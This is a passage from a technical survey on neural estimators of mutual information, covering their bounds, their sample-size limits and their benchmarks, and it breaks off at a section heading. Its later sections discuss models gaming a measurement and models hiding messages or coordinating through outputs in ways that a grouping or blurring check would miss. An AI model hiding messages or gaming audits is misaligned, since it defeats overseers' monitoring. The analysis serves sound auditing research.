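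An auditor with access to a model's log-probabilities can sometimes do without a trained critic. If x is a prompt and y the model's response, ln p(y|x), which the model provides, is an optimal critic for InfoNCE. Poole and colleagues add a matching upper bound, which leaves the true pair out of the denominator. On average, the mutual information lies between the two bounds, but they can be far apart. Suppose each response in a batch of K pairs is e^100 times less probable under any other prompt in the batch than under its own. The upper bound is then 100 nats, while the lower bound is at most ln K.

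### Why the other bounds depend on rare samples

The bounds that average an exponential over shuffled data have no such ceiling, but a few very rare pairs can determine the average.

Suppose X has 22,026 equally likely values and Y is an exact copy of X, so their mutual information I is ln 22,026, or 10 nats. The perfect critic for the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound gives a match a score of 11 and a mismatch an extremely low score. A shuffled pair matches by chance once in 22,026 draws and then adds 22,026 to the sum being averaged, while mismatches add practically nothing. The exact average is therefore 1, and the bound equals 11 − 1 = 10 nats, the true value. But 1,000 shuffled pairs contain no match in 96% of cases, and the estimate is then 11 nats. Most of the remaining cases contain one match, which raises the sample average to 22 and lowers the estimate to −11 nats. These low estimates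 bring the mean down to 10 nats, so the estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate is almost never close to 10.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this happens whenever the information is large. Let r be the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), which the perfect critic knows. Its average over shuffled data is 1, so its variance there is E_shuffled[r²] − 1. Weighting shuffled pairs by r turns them into true pairs, so E_shuffled[r²] equals E_paired[r]. An average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm, and the average of ln r over true pairs is I. With n independent shuffled pairs, therefore,

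variance ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

This holds at every n for the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound, and for MINE as n becomes large. The copying example meets it exactly.

If I is 10 nats, e^I − 1 is about 22,025, so a standard error of 0.1 nats (a variance of 0.01) requires at least 2.2 million samples. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is at least 4.7 nats. At 20 nats, a standard error of 0.1 would require about 49 billion samples. An auditor with N records can reduce the noise by averaging over all N(N − 1) mismatched pairs, but those pairs are not independent and the theorem does not cover them. An imperfect critic may also have a lower variance than the theorem states, but Song and Ermon note that it then gives a looser bound.

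McAllester and Stratos examine how large a Donsker–Varadhan estimate can be if it must be a certified lower bound. In the most favourable sample, all N true pairs get the critic's maximum score, F, and all N shuffled pairs get 0, so the formula gives F. However, N draws miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. If the critic scores F on such an event, the exact shuffled average is at least e^F/N, and the exact value of the bound is at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N. A lower bound with 99% confidence has to allow for this case, so it cannot exceed ln N. McAllester and Stratos also prove a logarithmic limit for every estimator, with or without a critic.

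### Trading variance for bias

Song and Ermon's remedy is to limit the influence of rare pairs. Their estimator, SMILE, keeps the Donsker–Varadhan formula but clips e^T in the shuffled average so that it stays between e^(−τ) and e^τ:

SMILE = E_paired[T] − ln E_shuffled[clip(e^T, e^(−τ), e^τ)]

A small τ reduces the variance but can increase the bias, while a very large τ reproduces MINE. In the copying example with τ = 5, an accidental match counts as 148 instead of 22,026, and a mismatch counts as 0.007 instead of almost nothing. From 1,000 shuffled pairs, the estimate is 15.0 nats when there is no match and 11.9 when there is one. These estimates vary much less than before, but both are too high, and with unlimited data the estimate would converge to 14.3 nats instead of 10. Clipping removes the property that made the formula a lower bound. Song and Ermon acknowledge this by putting "lower-bound"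 in quotation marks in the estimator's full name.

The copying example is extreme. On simulated normal variables, Song and Ermon found that SMILE could have nearly a hundred times less variance than the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator at a similar bias. But Abdelaleem and colleagues found that when the true information was 8 bits (5.5 nats), SMILE increasingly overestimated it as the sample grew.

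Poole and colleagues make a similar tradeoff, but their method still gives a lower bound. They combine the InfoNCE and Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bounds using a weight α, which raises the ceiling from ln K to ln(K/α). With K = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 4.2 to 8.8 nats, but the variance also increases. None of the bounds they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

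A critic trained with InfoNCE learns the ratio r only up to an unknown factor, because multiplying all K candidates' scores by the same number does not change how they compare. Ryu and colleagues fix the factor by adding the option that none of the candidates is the true partner, then average ln r over paired data. The resulting estimate needs no exponential average and is not capped at ln K. However, they deliberately give up the lower bound, so an auditor cannot tell from the method alone whether an estimate is too high or too low.

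### How a "lower bound" can exceed the truth

All the guarantees above assume exact averages, and a sample can break them through overfitting or through noise.

Overfitting is easiest to see with unrelated data. If 1,000 prompts are paired with 1,000 unrelated answers, all different, a large enough critic can memorise the pairs, scoring 20 for each one and 0 for everything else. On those records, Donsker–Varadhan gives 20 nats if the shuffled pairs contain none of the recorded ones, and InfoNCE with K = 1,000 gives 6.9 nats, although the true mutual information is zero. On new records the critic scores 0 everywhere, and both formulas correctly give zero. An auditor therefore has to evaluate the critic on records that weren't used to train it.

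Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits (2.8 nats) through ten hidden variables. During training, the estimates on the training data rose past the true value without slowing down, so the curve did not show when to stop. The held-out estimates rose at first and then collapsed below zero. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping where the held-out estimate peaks and reporting the training estimate from that moment, and *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) adopts the same rule. With this rule, several estimators came close to 4 bits from a few hundred samples. However, the reported estimate is computed on data the critic was trained on, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

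To check whether an estimate can be trusted, Abdelaleem and colleagues repeat it on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data. They extrapolate to unlimited data if the estimates change linearly with the number of parts, and otherwise advise reporting that the estimation failed. Their method requires the dependence between the variables to have few hidden dimensions. When they spread the same 4 bits over 500 hidden dimensions, the estimates stayed far below the true value even with about 100,000 samples.

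Held-out data remove overfitting but not noise. The copying example had a perfect critic and no training, yet its usual estimate was 11 nats instead of 10. For a critic fixed in advance, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan and InfoNCE estimates are, on average, at or below the true value. MINE lacks this guarantee because its formula subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average below the logarithm of the true average, and this pushes the estimate up. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

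An estimate can also be too low because the network is too small or has trained too briefly. *Neural Entropic Estimation* (2019) notes that a separate validation set can reveal overfitting, but underfitting is hard to detect without knowing the true value. A low held-out estimate may therefore mean that a model's reasoning and its answer share little information, or that the network underfit.

### The error in MINE's sample-size theorem

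Belghazi and colleagues stated a theorem that seems to contradict the exponential costs above. Suppose the critic's scores lie between −M and M, and the network has d adjustable parameters. According to the theorem, the estimate comes within ε of the best value this network could reach with exact averages, provided the number of samples is of the order of

M²(d ln(d/ε) + dM)/ε²

with some constants left out here. This grows only as a power of M and d.

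The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, in which the number of samples needed to estimate an average to a given accuracy grows with the square of the range of the values. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof uses M as the range for both T and e^T. Since T lies between −M and M, e^T can be as large as e^M, so M² must be replaced by a term of order e^(2M) or more. For M = 10, e^(2M) is about 485 million, while M² is 100. The 2021 revision of the MINE paper still contains the error.

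M must grow with the information being measured. With scores between −M and M, the Donsker–Varadhan formula cannot exceed 2M, so measuring 10 nats requires an M of at least 5, and the corrected sample size grows exponentially with the information. The correction does not affect the paper's separate result that MINE converges to the true value with a suitable network and enough data, but that result does not establish how much data is enough.

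### Alignment training as maximising a bound

Some researchers have found the same formulas in alignment training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and the language model learns to write responses with high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, treat the reward model as a critic. They imagine a second model that writes only preferred responses, and interpret training as maximising the Donsker–Varadhan bound on the mutual information between this model and the one being trained. With one preferred and one rejected response, their version of the bound reduces to the usual loss for reward models. *InfoPO*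 (2025) derives DPO from InfoNCE instead.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) explicitly uses such a bound. It trains a model to increase InfoNCE between written principles and the responses they lead to, using the model's own probabilities as the critic. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the idea to a wider family of divergences and cautions that these divergences may behave differently when training on finite samples.

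If these readings are right, they explain what the training pushes towards, but the training loss still does not measure mutual information. A comparison between one preferred and one rejected response, treated as InfoNCE, has K = 2, so its estimate cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however much information the model has learned. The estimate can also rise because the critic has improved, even when the information has stayed the same.

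Training can succeed even when the estimate of mutual information is inaccurate, because it only needs to know which changes to the model are improvements. An unknown constant such as H(X) in the Barber–Agakov formula makes the bound's value unknown but doesn't affect which changes raise it. Lv and colleagues say they aim to maximise mutual information rather than measure it precisely. They replace the Donsker–Varadhan bound with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but bounded. The replacement gives steadier training signals, although it was not consistently more accurate in their test. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) supports the substitution with a proof that maximising the Jensen–Shannon objective raises a lower bound on the true mutual information.

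Estimating mutual information more accurately does not necessarily improve training. When Ryu and colleagues trained an image network with their more accurate estimator, a classifier built on the network was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the network was trained with plain InfoNCE. Song and Ermon suspect that when training with these bounds succeeds, the reason may have little to do with mutual information.

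## Limits that hold for every estimator

The exponential sample requirements described so far apply to particular methods. McAllester and Stratos proved that any method needs exponentially many samples if it must output a certified lower bound on large values.

Their main theorem covers any rule B that gives a certified lower bound on I(X;Y) from N samples at 99% confidence. If N is at least 50, then for every distribution

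B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. The true mutual information does not appear in this formula. It could be 50 nats or 5,000, and the certified figure would almost always stay under the same ceiling. A thousand samples can certify at most 18.8 nats, a million 32.6 and a billion 46.4. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples, or 13,000 years of collecting a billion per second.

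### A rare component that the samples miss

McAllester and Stratos first prove a similar limit for the KL divergence. Suppose an auditor wants a certified lower bound on KL(P‖Q), knows P exactly, and has N samples from Q. Mix a small share of P into Q:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P

Q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the ratio of P to Q̃ never exceeds N. KL(P‖Q̃) is therefore at most ln N, however large KL(P‖Q) is.

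Each draw from Q̃ comes from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. All N draws come from Q with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 0.37 as N grows. When this happens, the samples have the same distribution as N draws from Q.

Let δ be the failure probability the certificate allows. If the rule returned more than ln N on samples from Q with probability above 4δ, it would do so on samples from Q̃ with probability above ¼ × 4δ = δ. But the true divergence from Q̃ is at most ln N, so the rule would fail on those samples with probability above δ, which the certificate rules out. On samples from Q, its output is therefore at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

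For example, let P be a model that writes only French and Q one that writes only English, so that KL(P‖Q) is infinite. A third model writes like Q, except that each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn from P instead. The divergence of P from this third model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In 37% of samples of 1,000 replies from the third model, every reply is in English, so an auditor who certified a divergence of at least 20 nats whenever that happened would be wrong about this model 37% of the time.

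The ceiling also applies to an auditor who has only samples from both distributions, because knowing P exactly can only help. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state this samples-only version in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*.

The result does not fully settle the case of mutual information, where Q is the distribution of shuffled pairs. Mixing true pairs into shuffled ones makes X and Y dependent, so a rule designed only for mutual information may not be valid for the mixture. McAllester and Stratos therefore prove their main theorem through entropy.

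### A long tail that looks short

For discrete variables, I(X;Y) is at most H(X), so any certified lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. To show that no certified lower bound on mutual information can be large, it is therefore enough to show this for entropy.

Sort the outcomes of a distribution p from most to least likely, and choose a whole number k. Build a second distribution p̃ as follows. Leave the first kN² outcomes unchanged, spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² outcomes, and drop the rest. Because p̃ has at most 2kN² outcomes, its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). (If p itself has no more outcomes than that, its own entropy is already below the ceiling.)

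If we draw N samples from p and replace each draw from the tail with a random draw from the flat tail of p̃, we get N samples from p̃. If no tail outcome occurs twice in either set, both sets have the same pattern of repeats, meaning the same number of outcomes seen once, twice and so on.

Repeats in the tail are rare. An outcome with kN² others ranked above it has probability at most 1/(kN²), and the same limit applies to the flat tail. Any two draws therefore land on the same tail outcome with probability at most 1/(kN²). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of draws, so the chance of a tail repeat is below 1/(2k) in each set and below 1/k overall.

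A certified bound exceeds ln(2kN²) with probability at most δ on samples from p̃, and therefore with probability at most δ + 1/k on samples from p. With δ = 0.01 and k = 74, the ceiling is 2 ln N + 5 and the failure probability is at most 0.024, lower than the 0.04 in the theorem. This pairing of the two sets of samples comes from *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, which also extends the argument to other divergences.

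The proof covers rules that use only the pattern of repeats, but a rule might also use the outcomes themselves, such as the wording of the texts. A resampling argument extends the ceiling to these rules. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) applies the same argument to a different problem. We first draw a list of M pairs (x,y) from the true distribution, then draw N pairs from the list. If we draw without replacement, the N pairs are ordinary samples from the true distribution. If we draw with replacement, they are samples from the list's own distribution, whose mutual information is at most ln M. The two procedures differ only if some entry comes up twice, which has a probability of at most N²/(2M) (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A certified bound must also be valid for the list's distribution, so setting M = 148N² gives the same ceiling of 2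 ln N + 5 for any rule, with a failure probability of 0.013.

Suppose one model writes 20-token texts by choosing uniformly at random from all 10⁹⁴ possible ones, so its entropy is 216 nats. Another chooses uniformly at random from a fixed list of 148 million such texts, so its entropy is 18.8 nats. The chance that 1,000 samples from the second model include any repeat is only 0.3%. Without a repeat, an auditor who doesn't know the list cannot tell the two models apart.

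### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to guaranteed lower bounds on large values when the auditor assumes nothing about the distribution. Changing any of these conditions can change the answer.

Small values are well below the ceiling, and auditors can certify them, although doing so may take many records for other reasons. Stefani and colleagues give a sample-size formula for their simplest interval. By that formula, a margin of 0.1 nats at 95% confidence takes about 113,000 records for two yes-or-no variables and about 3 million for two ten-valued variables.

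An assumption about the distribution can also raise the ceiling. Suppose an auditor assumes that the data consist of 128 independent pairs of normal variables, all with the same unknown correlation. If the correlation is 0.9, the mutual information is 106.3 nats. A thousand records contain 128,000 examples of the correlated pair, so the standard error of the estimated total is about 0.3 nats. The auditor can then justify a lower bound of 105 nats, provided the assumption is correct. Without the assumption, the ceiling would be 18.8 nats.

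Some assumptions make estimation possible but still require exponentially many samples. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) proves that the worst-case mean-square error of any estimate of the KL divergence from samples is infinite, even with two outcomes. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads with probability 10⁻⁶, the divergence KL(P‖Q) is 6.2 nats. If Q gives heads with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, it is 68.4 nats. In both cases, a thousand samples from Q will almost certainly all be tails. Estimation becomes possible if no outcome is more than u times as likely under P as under Q, and the required number of samples from Q then grows in proportion to u. But this assumption also limits the divergence to ln u, so the required number of samples is still exponential in the largest divergence allowed.

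Smoothness assumptions can have similar drawbacks. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) analyses an estimator based on diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from data. If a certain function of the data has limited steepness, the number of samples needed grows only linearly with the dimension of X and less than linearly with the mutual information. For a single pair of normal variables, however, that steepness is about e^(2I), or 485 million when they share 10 nats. The result is useful when the information is spread thinly over many components, as in the example with 128 pairs.

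*Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) gives guarantees for smooth densities with a positive minimum and a finite maximum. The root-mean-square error from fitting the densities shrinks with sample size N as N^(−a), where a = 2α/(2α + dx + dy), α measures smoothness, and dx and dy are the dimensions of X and Y. With α = 2 and ten dimensions each, halving this error takes 64 times as much data. With 500 dimensions each, which is typical of embeddings, it takes about 4 × 10⁷⁵ times as much.

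### Cheap upper bounds and the difference of entropies

An upper bound on entropy has no comparable ceiling. Let q be any model that assigns probabilities to the outcomes. Its average surprise on data from p is the cross-entropy:

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Since the divergence is never negative, the cross-entropy is never below the entropy. Estimating it requires only the average of −ln q(x) over fresh samples. If this loss always lies between 0 and F, the sample average is within

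F √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos point out that a language model has such a limit F if it always leaves some probability for every character.

For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, mixing 1% of uniform guessing into the model's predictions keeps the loss below about 308 nats per text. If the average loss on 10,000 new texts is 60 nats, the entropy is at most 65 nats at 99% confidence. A million texts would shrink the margin from 5 nats to 0.5, but certifying that the entropy is at least 60 nats would take about 880 billion texts.

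Producing one model that predicts the data is enough to show that they are predictable, but showing that they are unpredictable requires ruling out every better model, including models that nobody has built. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that superintelligence does not exist. Müller and colleagues find the same asymmetry for the lowest error that any model in a class can achieve. Testing one model gives an upper limit on this error, but a nontrivial lower limit is impossible without assumptions if the class can fit far more than N² data points perfectly.

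McAllester and Stratos use the cheap direction twice. They train one model, q(x), to predict x alone and another, q(x|y), to predict x from y. The difference-of-entropies estimator subtracts one average loss from the other:

Î = average of −ln q(x) − average of −ln q(x|y)

Each term overestimates its entropy by the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model. Apart from sampling noise, the error is therefore the first model's divergence minus the second's, and it can have either sign. If H(X) were known, using it as the first term would give the Barber–Agakov lower bound. If an upper bound is used in place of H(X), the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

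In the example of the writing assistant that complies 80% of the time, suppose the first model predicts 60% brief instructions instead of 50%, and the second assumes 70% compliance. The estimate is 0.714 − 0.526 = 0.188 nats, close to the true 0.193 because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting only the second model would raise the estimate to 0.213 nats, and correcting only the first would lower it to the Barber–Agakov bound of 0.167 nats.

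Ni and Lotz try to make the errors cancel by using one neural network for both predictions and switching off the connections from y when predicting x alone (*A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, 2025). Foresti and colleagues note that sharing a network reduces the bias but has no formal guarantee.

The estimator avoids the exponential averages that make MINE unstable, so large values are in principle no harder to estimate than small ones. An error of 2 nats hardly matters if the true value is 100, but it can exceed a small true value. For shuffled pairs of news articles, whose true mutual information is zero, McAllester and Stratos obtained −2.4 bits.

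### Whether worst cases matter in practice

The proofs rely on distributions constructed to make estimators fail. One might object that real data don't resemble these distributions, in which case an estimator that performs well on realistic tests could be trusted without a certificate.

But some ordinary distributions cause the same difficulty. In an example from Foresti and colleagues, X is a random number between 0 and 1, and Y records which of n equal intervals contains it. The mutual information is ln n, or 18.4 nats for n = 10⁸ and 27.6 nats for n = 10¹². In both cases, 1,000 records will almost certainly contain 1,000 different values of Y. An auditor who suspects that Y is a rounded version of X can work out n from a few records, but this relies on an assumption about the data.

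In their tests on low-dimensional data, every estimator levelled off at high values, even for normal variables. They attribute part of this to limited numerical precision, so it supports the theorem less than it seems to. Two normal variables whose correlation differs from 1 by 10⁻⁶, about the precision of standard computer arithmetic, have a mutual information of only 6.56 nats.

Distributions much like the ones in the proof can arise by accident. Suppose a language model's software seeds its random number generator with 32 bits. A given prompt then has at most 4.3 billion possible replies, with an entropy of at most 22.2 nats, however long and varied the replies are. A thousand of these replies would look the same as a thousand generated with true randomness. For many purposes the difference is harmless, because no one without the seed could predict the seeded replies any better than the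 truly random ones.

The worst case matters more when someone has a reason to mislead the auditor. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* treats the evaluated agents as adversaries who may alter the distribution of their reports. It interprets the replacement of the tail as mode collapse, in which a model draws on a limited set of responses that still look varied in a small sample. The attacks in its experiments are milder, such as changing the case of letters or adding padding, so they do not show that anyone would carry out the worst case, but good results on ordinary data do not rule it out. A researcher comparing two training methods can reasonably rely on such results, but a developer who claims 99% confidence against a model that may be gaming the measurement needs either a certificate or an assumption that the model cannot violate.

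### Claims that little information is shared

Some safety claims need an upper bound, and others need a lower bound. The table shows what can be certified from samples alone when the outcomes are long texts or embeddings, which rarely or never repeat.

| Claim | Bound needed | What N samples can certify without assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning and the answer share much information | Lower, on mutual information | At most about 2 ln N + 5 nats |
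| Two outputs share almost no information | Upper, on mutual information | No more than an upper bound on the entropy of either output |
| The model's answers are varied | Lower, on entropy | At most about 2 ln N + 5 nats |
| The model's answers are predictable | Upper, on entropy | Any value that a good enough predictor achieves |
| The model has moved away from its reference | Lower, on KL divergence | At most about ln N nats |
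| The model has stayed close to its reference | Upper, on KL divergence | Nothing useful |

To show that a model hides no messages in its outputs, or that two copies of it are not coordinating, a developer needs an upper bound on mutual information. A low value from MINE or InfoNCE does not provide one, because the critic may have underfit and missed most of the dependence. The true value could be 50 nats even when the certified lower bound is 0.1 nats.

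Replacing the critic with another method does not solve the problem. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) studies upper bounds on the total variation between two continuous distributions. It proves that any bound valid at 99% confidence without assumptions must equal 1, the largest possible value, at least 99% of the time, even if the distributions are identical and no matter how many samples are used. The resampling argument shows why. If we replace each distribution with a very long list of its own samples, the two lists have no entry in common, so the total variation between them is 1, but a small sample from the lists looks just like a sample from the original distributions.

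The same reasoning applies to mutual information. Let X and Y be independent continuous variables, and draw a list of M pairs. Each x occurs only once on the list, so x determines y in the list's distribution, and the mutual information is ln M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, a certified upper bound must be infinite at least 99% of the time, although the true mutual information is zero. For long texts, the bound need not be infinite because the number of possible texts is finite, but it can still be far too high to support the claim.

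*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) described this kind of asymmetry long before the work on neural estimators. For example, a sample can establish with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three unless we make assumptions about the distribution, because other peaks may be too narrow to detect.

Hore and Barber address this by blurring both distributions with the same random noise before comparing them. The total variation distance between the blurred distributions has useful upper and lower bounds that require no assumptions. But blurring can only reduce the distance, so a small distance after blurring does not rule out differences finer than the noise. For example, blurring could erase a message that a model hid in tiny changes to an embedding.

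Grouping the outcomes makes it possible to test claims that mutual information is below a given value. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study tests that distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε when the alphabet sizes are known. For two variables with d values each, such a test needs about d/ε samples when ε is small, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 groups for each variable and ε = 0.1 nats, that is on the order of 10,000 samples, far fewer than the million cells in the table. For conditional mutual information with three variables of d values each, about d^(7/4)/ε samples are enough, or roughly 32,000 at the same ε with 100 groups each for prompts, reasoning and answers. If such a test finds no dependence, that is evidence that the mutual information is below ε, because the test would probably have detected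 a higher value.

The evidence applies only to the groups. A model that wanted to hide a message could put it in differences that the grouping ignores.

Limiting what a model can output gives a stronger upper bound, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. If a model must choose one of four options, its answer can share at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information with any other variable, and this bound requires no samples. For longer outputs, a cross-entropy measurement gives the same kind of upper bound, but the bound is low only if the outputs are predictable.

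## Tests on data whose information content is known

The limits on certified bounds do not rule out an estimator that is usually right but has no guarantee. To look for one, researchers test estimators on data whose true mutual information they can calculate, typically normal variables. Two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Mutual information adds across independent pairs, so twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.795 share 10 nats.

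### Raising the information in steps

Song and Ermon gave X and Y 20 dimensions each and raised the true information from 2 to 10 nats in steps of 2. At each level the critics trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh pairs, or 256,000 pairs in total. A second version of the test replaced every y with y³, which loses nothing and so leaves the true information unchanged. These are the errors at 10 nats:

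| Estimator | Bias, normal data | Variance, normal data | Bias, cubed data | Variance, cubed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.89 | 0.00 | 5.99 | 0.01 |
| Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 | 3.23 |
| SMILE without clipping (MINE's formula) | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| Difference of entropies, flow models | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.55 | 1.02 |

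With 64 pairs in a batch, InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed 4.16 nats, so they were at least 5.84 nats too low when the true mutual information was 10 nats. On the normally distributed data, the variance of the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator rose from 0.06 at 2 nats to 1.36 at 6 nats and 99 at 10 nats, consistent with Song and Ermon's proof that it grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

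The method in the last row fits flow models, which are neural networks built from reversible steps, to X, to Y and to the pairs, then combines the three entropy estimates. It did very well on the normal data but worse than every version of SMILE after cubing. Cubing each variable does not change the mutual information, but it made the other methods less accurate too. Even at 2 nats, their biases rose from between 0.12 and 0.25 nats to between 0.47 and 0.72.

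McAllester and Stratos went to much higher values, with 128 dimensions for each variable and 3,000 training steps on batches of 128 fresh pairs. All values are in nats:

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | Difference of entropies, normal model | Difference of entropies, logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
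| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

These figures are best cases because McAllester and Stratos chose each estimator's settings by comparing its final estimate with the true value. They also report that MINE and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator were so unstable at high values that the figures do not represent typical runs.

The difference of entropies came within about 2% of the true value at every level. But its normal model had exactly the right form for the data, and the logistic distribution is a similar bell curve. The flow models had trouble with cubed data, which suggests that much of this accuracy depends on having a suitable model.

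### Consistency checks on images

The mutual information between a photograph and its top half is unknown, but some relations between mutual informations hold whatever their values. Song and Ermon used three of these relations to test estimators on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. X was an image, and Y was the same image with all but the top few rows blacked out.

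The independence check requires an estimate of zero when Y contains no rows. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE passed, but an estimator that takes a difference of entropies failed. It used variational autoencoders, a kind of network that generates images.

For the data-processing check, Song and Ermon duplicated the image and added to Y a copy of Y with three fewer rows visible. This copy adds no information, so the estimate should stay the same. InfoNCE and SMILE passed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while MINE did poorly on MNIST and the difference of entropies did poorly on CIFAR-10.

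The additivity check estimates the mutual information between two unrelated images and the top rows of both, which should be twice the estimate for one image. The difference-of-entropies estimator was nearly perfect. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all failed unless very few rows were included. With more rows, their estimates barely rose when the second image was added.

The ceiling of ln K offers a simple explanation for the InfoNCE results. Because Y is a part of X, the two share the whole entropy of the visible rows, which soon exceeds ln K. An estimate that has reached this ceiling with one image cannot double with two. It also passes the data-processing check easily, because adding redundant data does not change it. In a further test with scaled, rotated and shifted digits, the InfoNCE ratio was 1.00 in all six cases, although the correct ratio was 2 in three of them. An auditor who runs only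 the data-processing check could therefore mistake a saturated estimator for a reliable one.

### Wider benchmarks and current standings

By 2023 most published tests still used normal variables or simple transformations of them. Paweł Czyż and colleagues then published *Beyond Normal*, a collection of 40 tasks that became the standard reference. It includes heavy-tailed distributions, spirals and rolled-up surfaces, with up to 50 dimensions per variable. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods already did well on the low-dimensional tasks, so success on them is a weak argument for neural networks. The amounts of information can also be small, ranging from 0.18 to 1.62 nats in the seven tasks that Abdelaleem and colleagues chose as representative.

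Foresti and colleagues (2026) benchmarked nearest-neighbour methods, critics and MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, and concluded that no method is best in every case. With one to three dimensions per variable and true values from 0 to 10 nats, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics, especially at high values, and needed far less computing. Extra data did not fix the critics' inaccuracy. In one-dimensional tests, the average error of a typical InfoNCE network fell from 3.07 with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000.

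MINDE performed best with many dimensions and large true values, but it needed the most data and tended to overestimate when given too little. With 64 dimensions per variable, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats on normally distributed data. When Foresti and colleagues converted each coordinate to a uniform distribution, which, like cubing, loses no information, the estimate fell to about 50 nats.

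Some data are difficult for almost any method because most of the information comes from rare events. Suppose 99% of pairs carry 0.01 nats each and the other 1% carry 18.4 nats. The average is 0.19 nats, about the same as for the writing assistant that complies 80% of the time, but the standard deviation of a single pair is 1.8 nats. Even someone who knew the exact log ratio for every pair would need about 34,000 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.01. In the experiments, the error was mostly bias because the networks failed to learn the rare part at all.

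Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on real images by pairing each MNIST digit with another image of the same digit. If the two images share only the digit, and the digit is always legible, their true mutual information is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With 50,000 pairs, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and MINDE by 0.51, while InfoNCE and the nearest-neighbour methods exceeded the time limit. In a similar test, the researchers encoded up to 5 nats in the brightness of the images. At 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30 nats and MINDE by 0.93.

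On CIFAR-10, the critics failed with raw pixels but were almost perfect after another network had compressed each image to a short list of numbers. With 16 numbers per image, the method of Kraskov and colleagues was off by at most 0.01 nats and InfoNCE by at most 0.03. With 512, InfoNCE and MINE were still within 0.05 nats of the true value. Such compression helps only if it keeps the information the two images share, which here was just the class of object.

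For discrete data such as text, Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, introduced INFO-SEDD, which trains a diffusion model directly on sequences of symbols. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of artificial sequences whose length grew along with the information they shared:

| True value | INFO-SEDD | MINDE | SMILE | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
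| 20 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 23.1 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 20.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 7.2 |

SMILE's estimates fell from 23.1 to 19.0 while the true mutual information rose from 20 to 50. An auditor who used SMILE to compare these datasets would have ranked the last four in reverse order. Ranking is much more reliable at low values. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) describes ten sets of 10,000 image pairs with true values from 0.03 to 1.39, and every method's estimates rose with the true value.

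### How 256 samples can be enough in 500 dimensions

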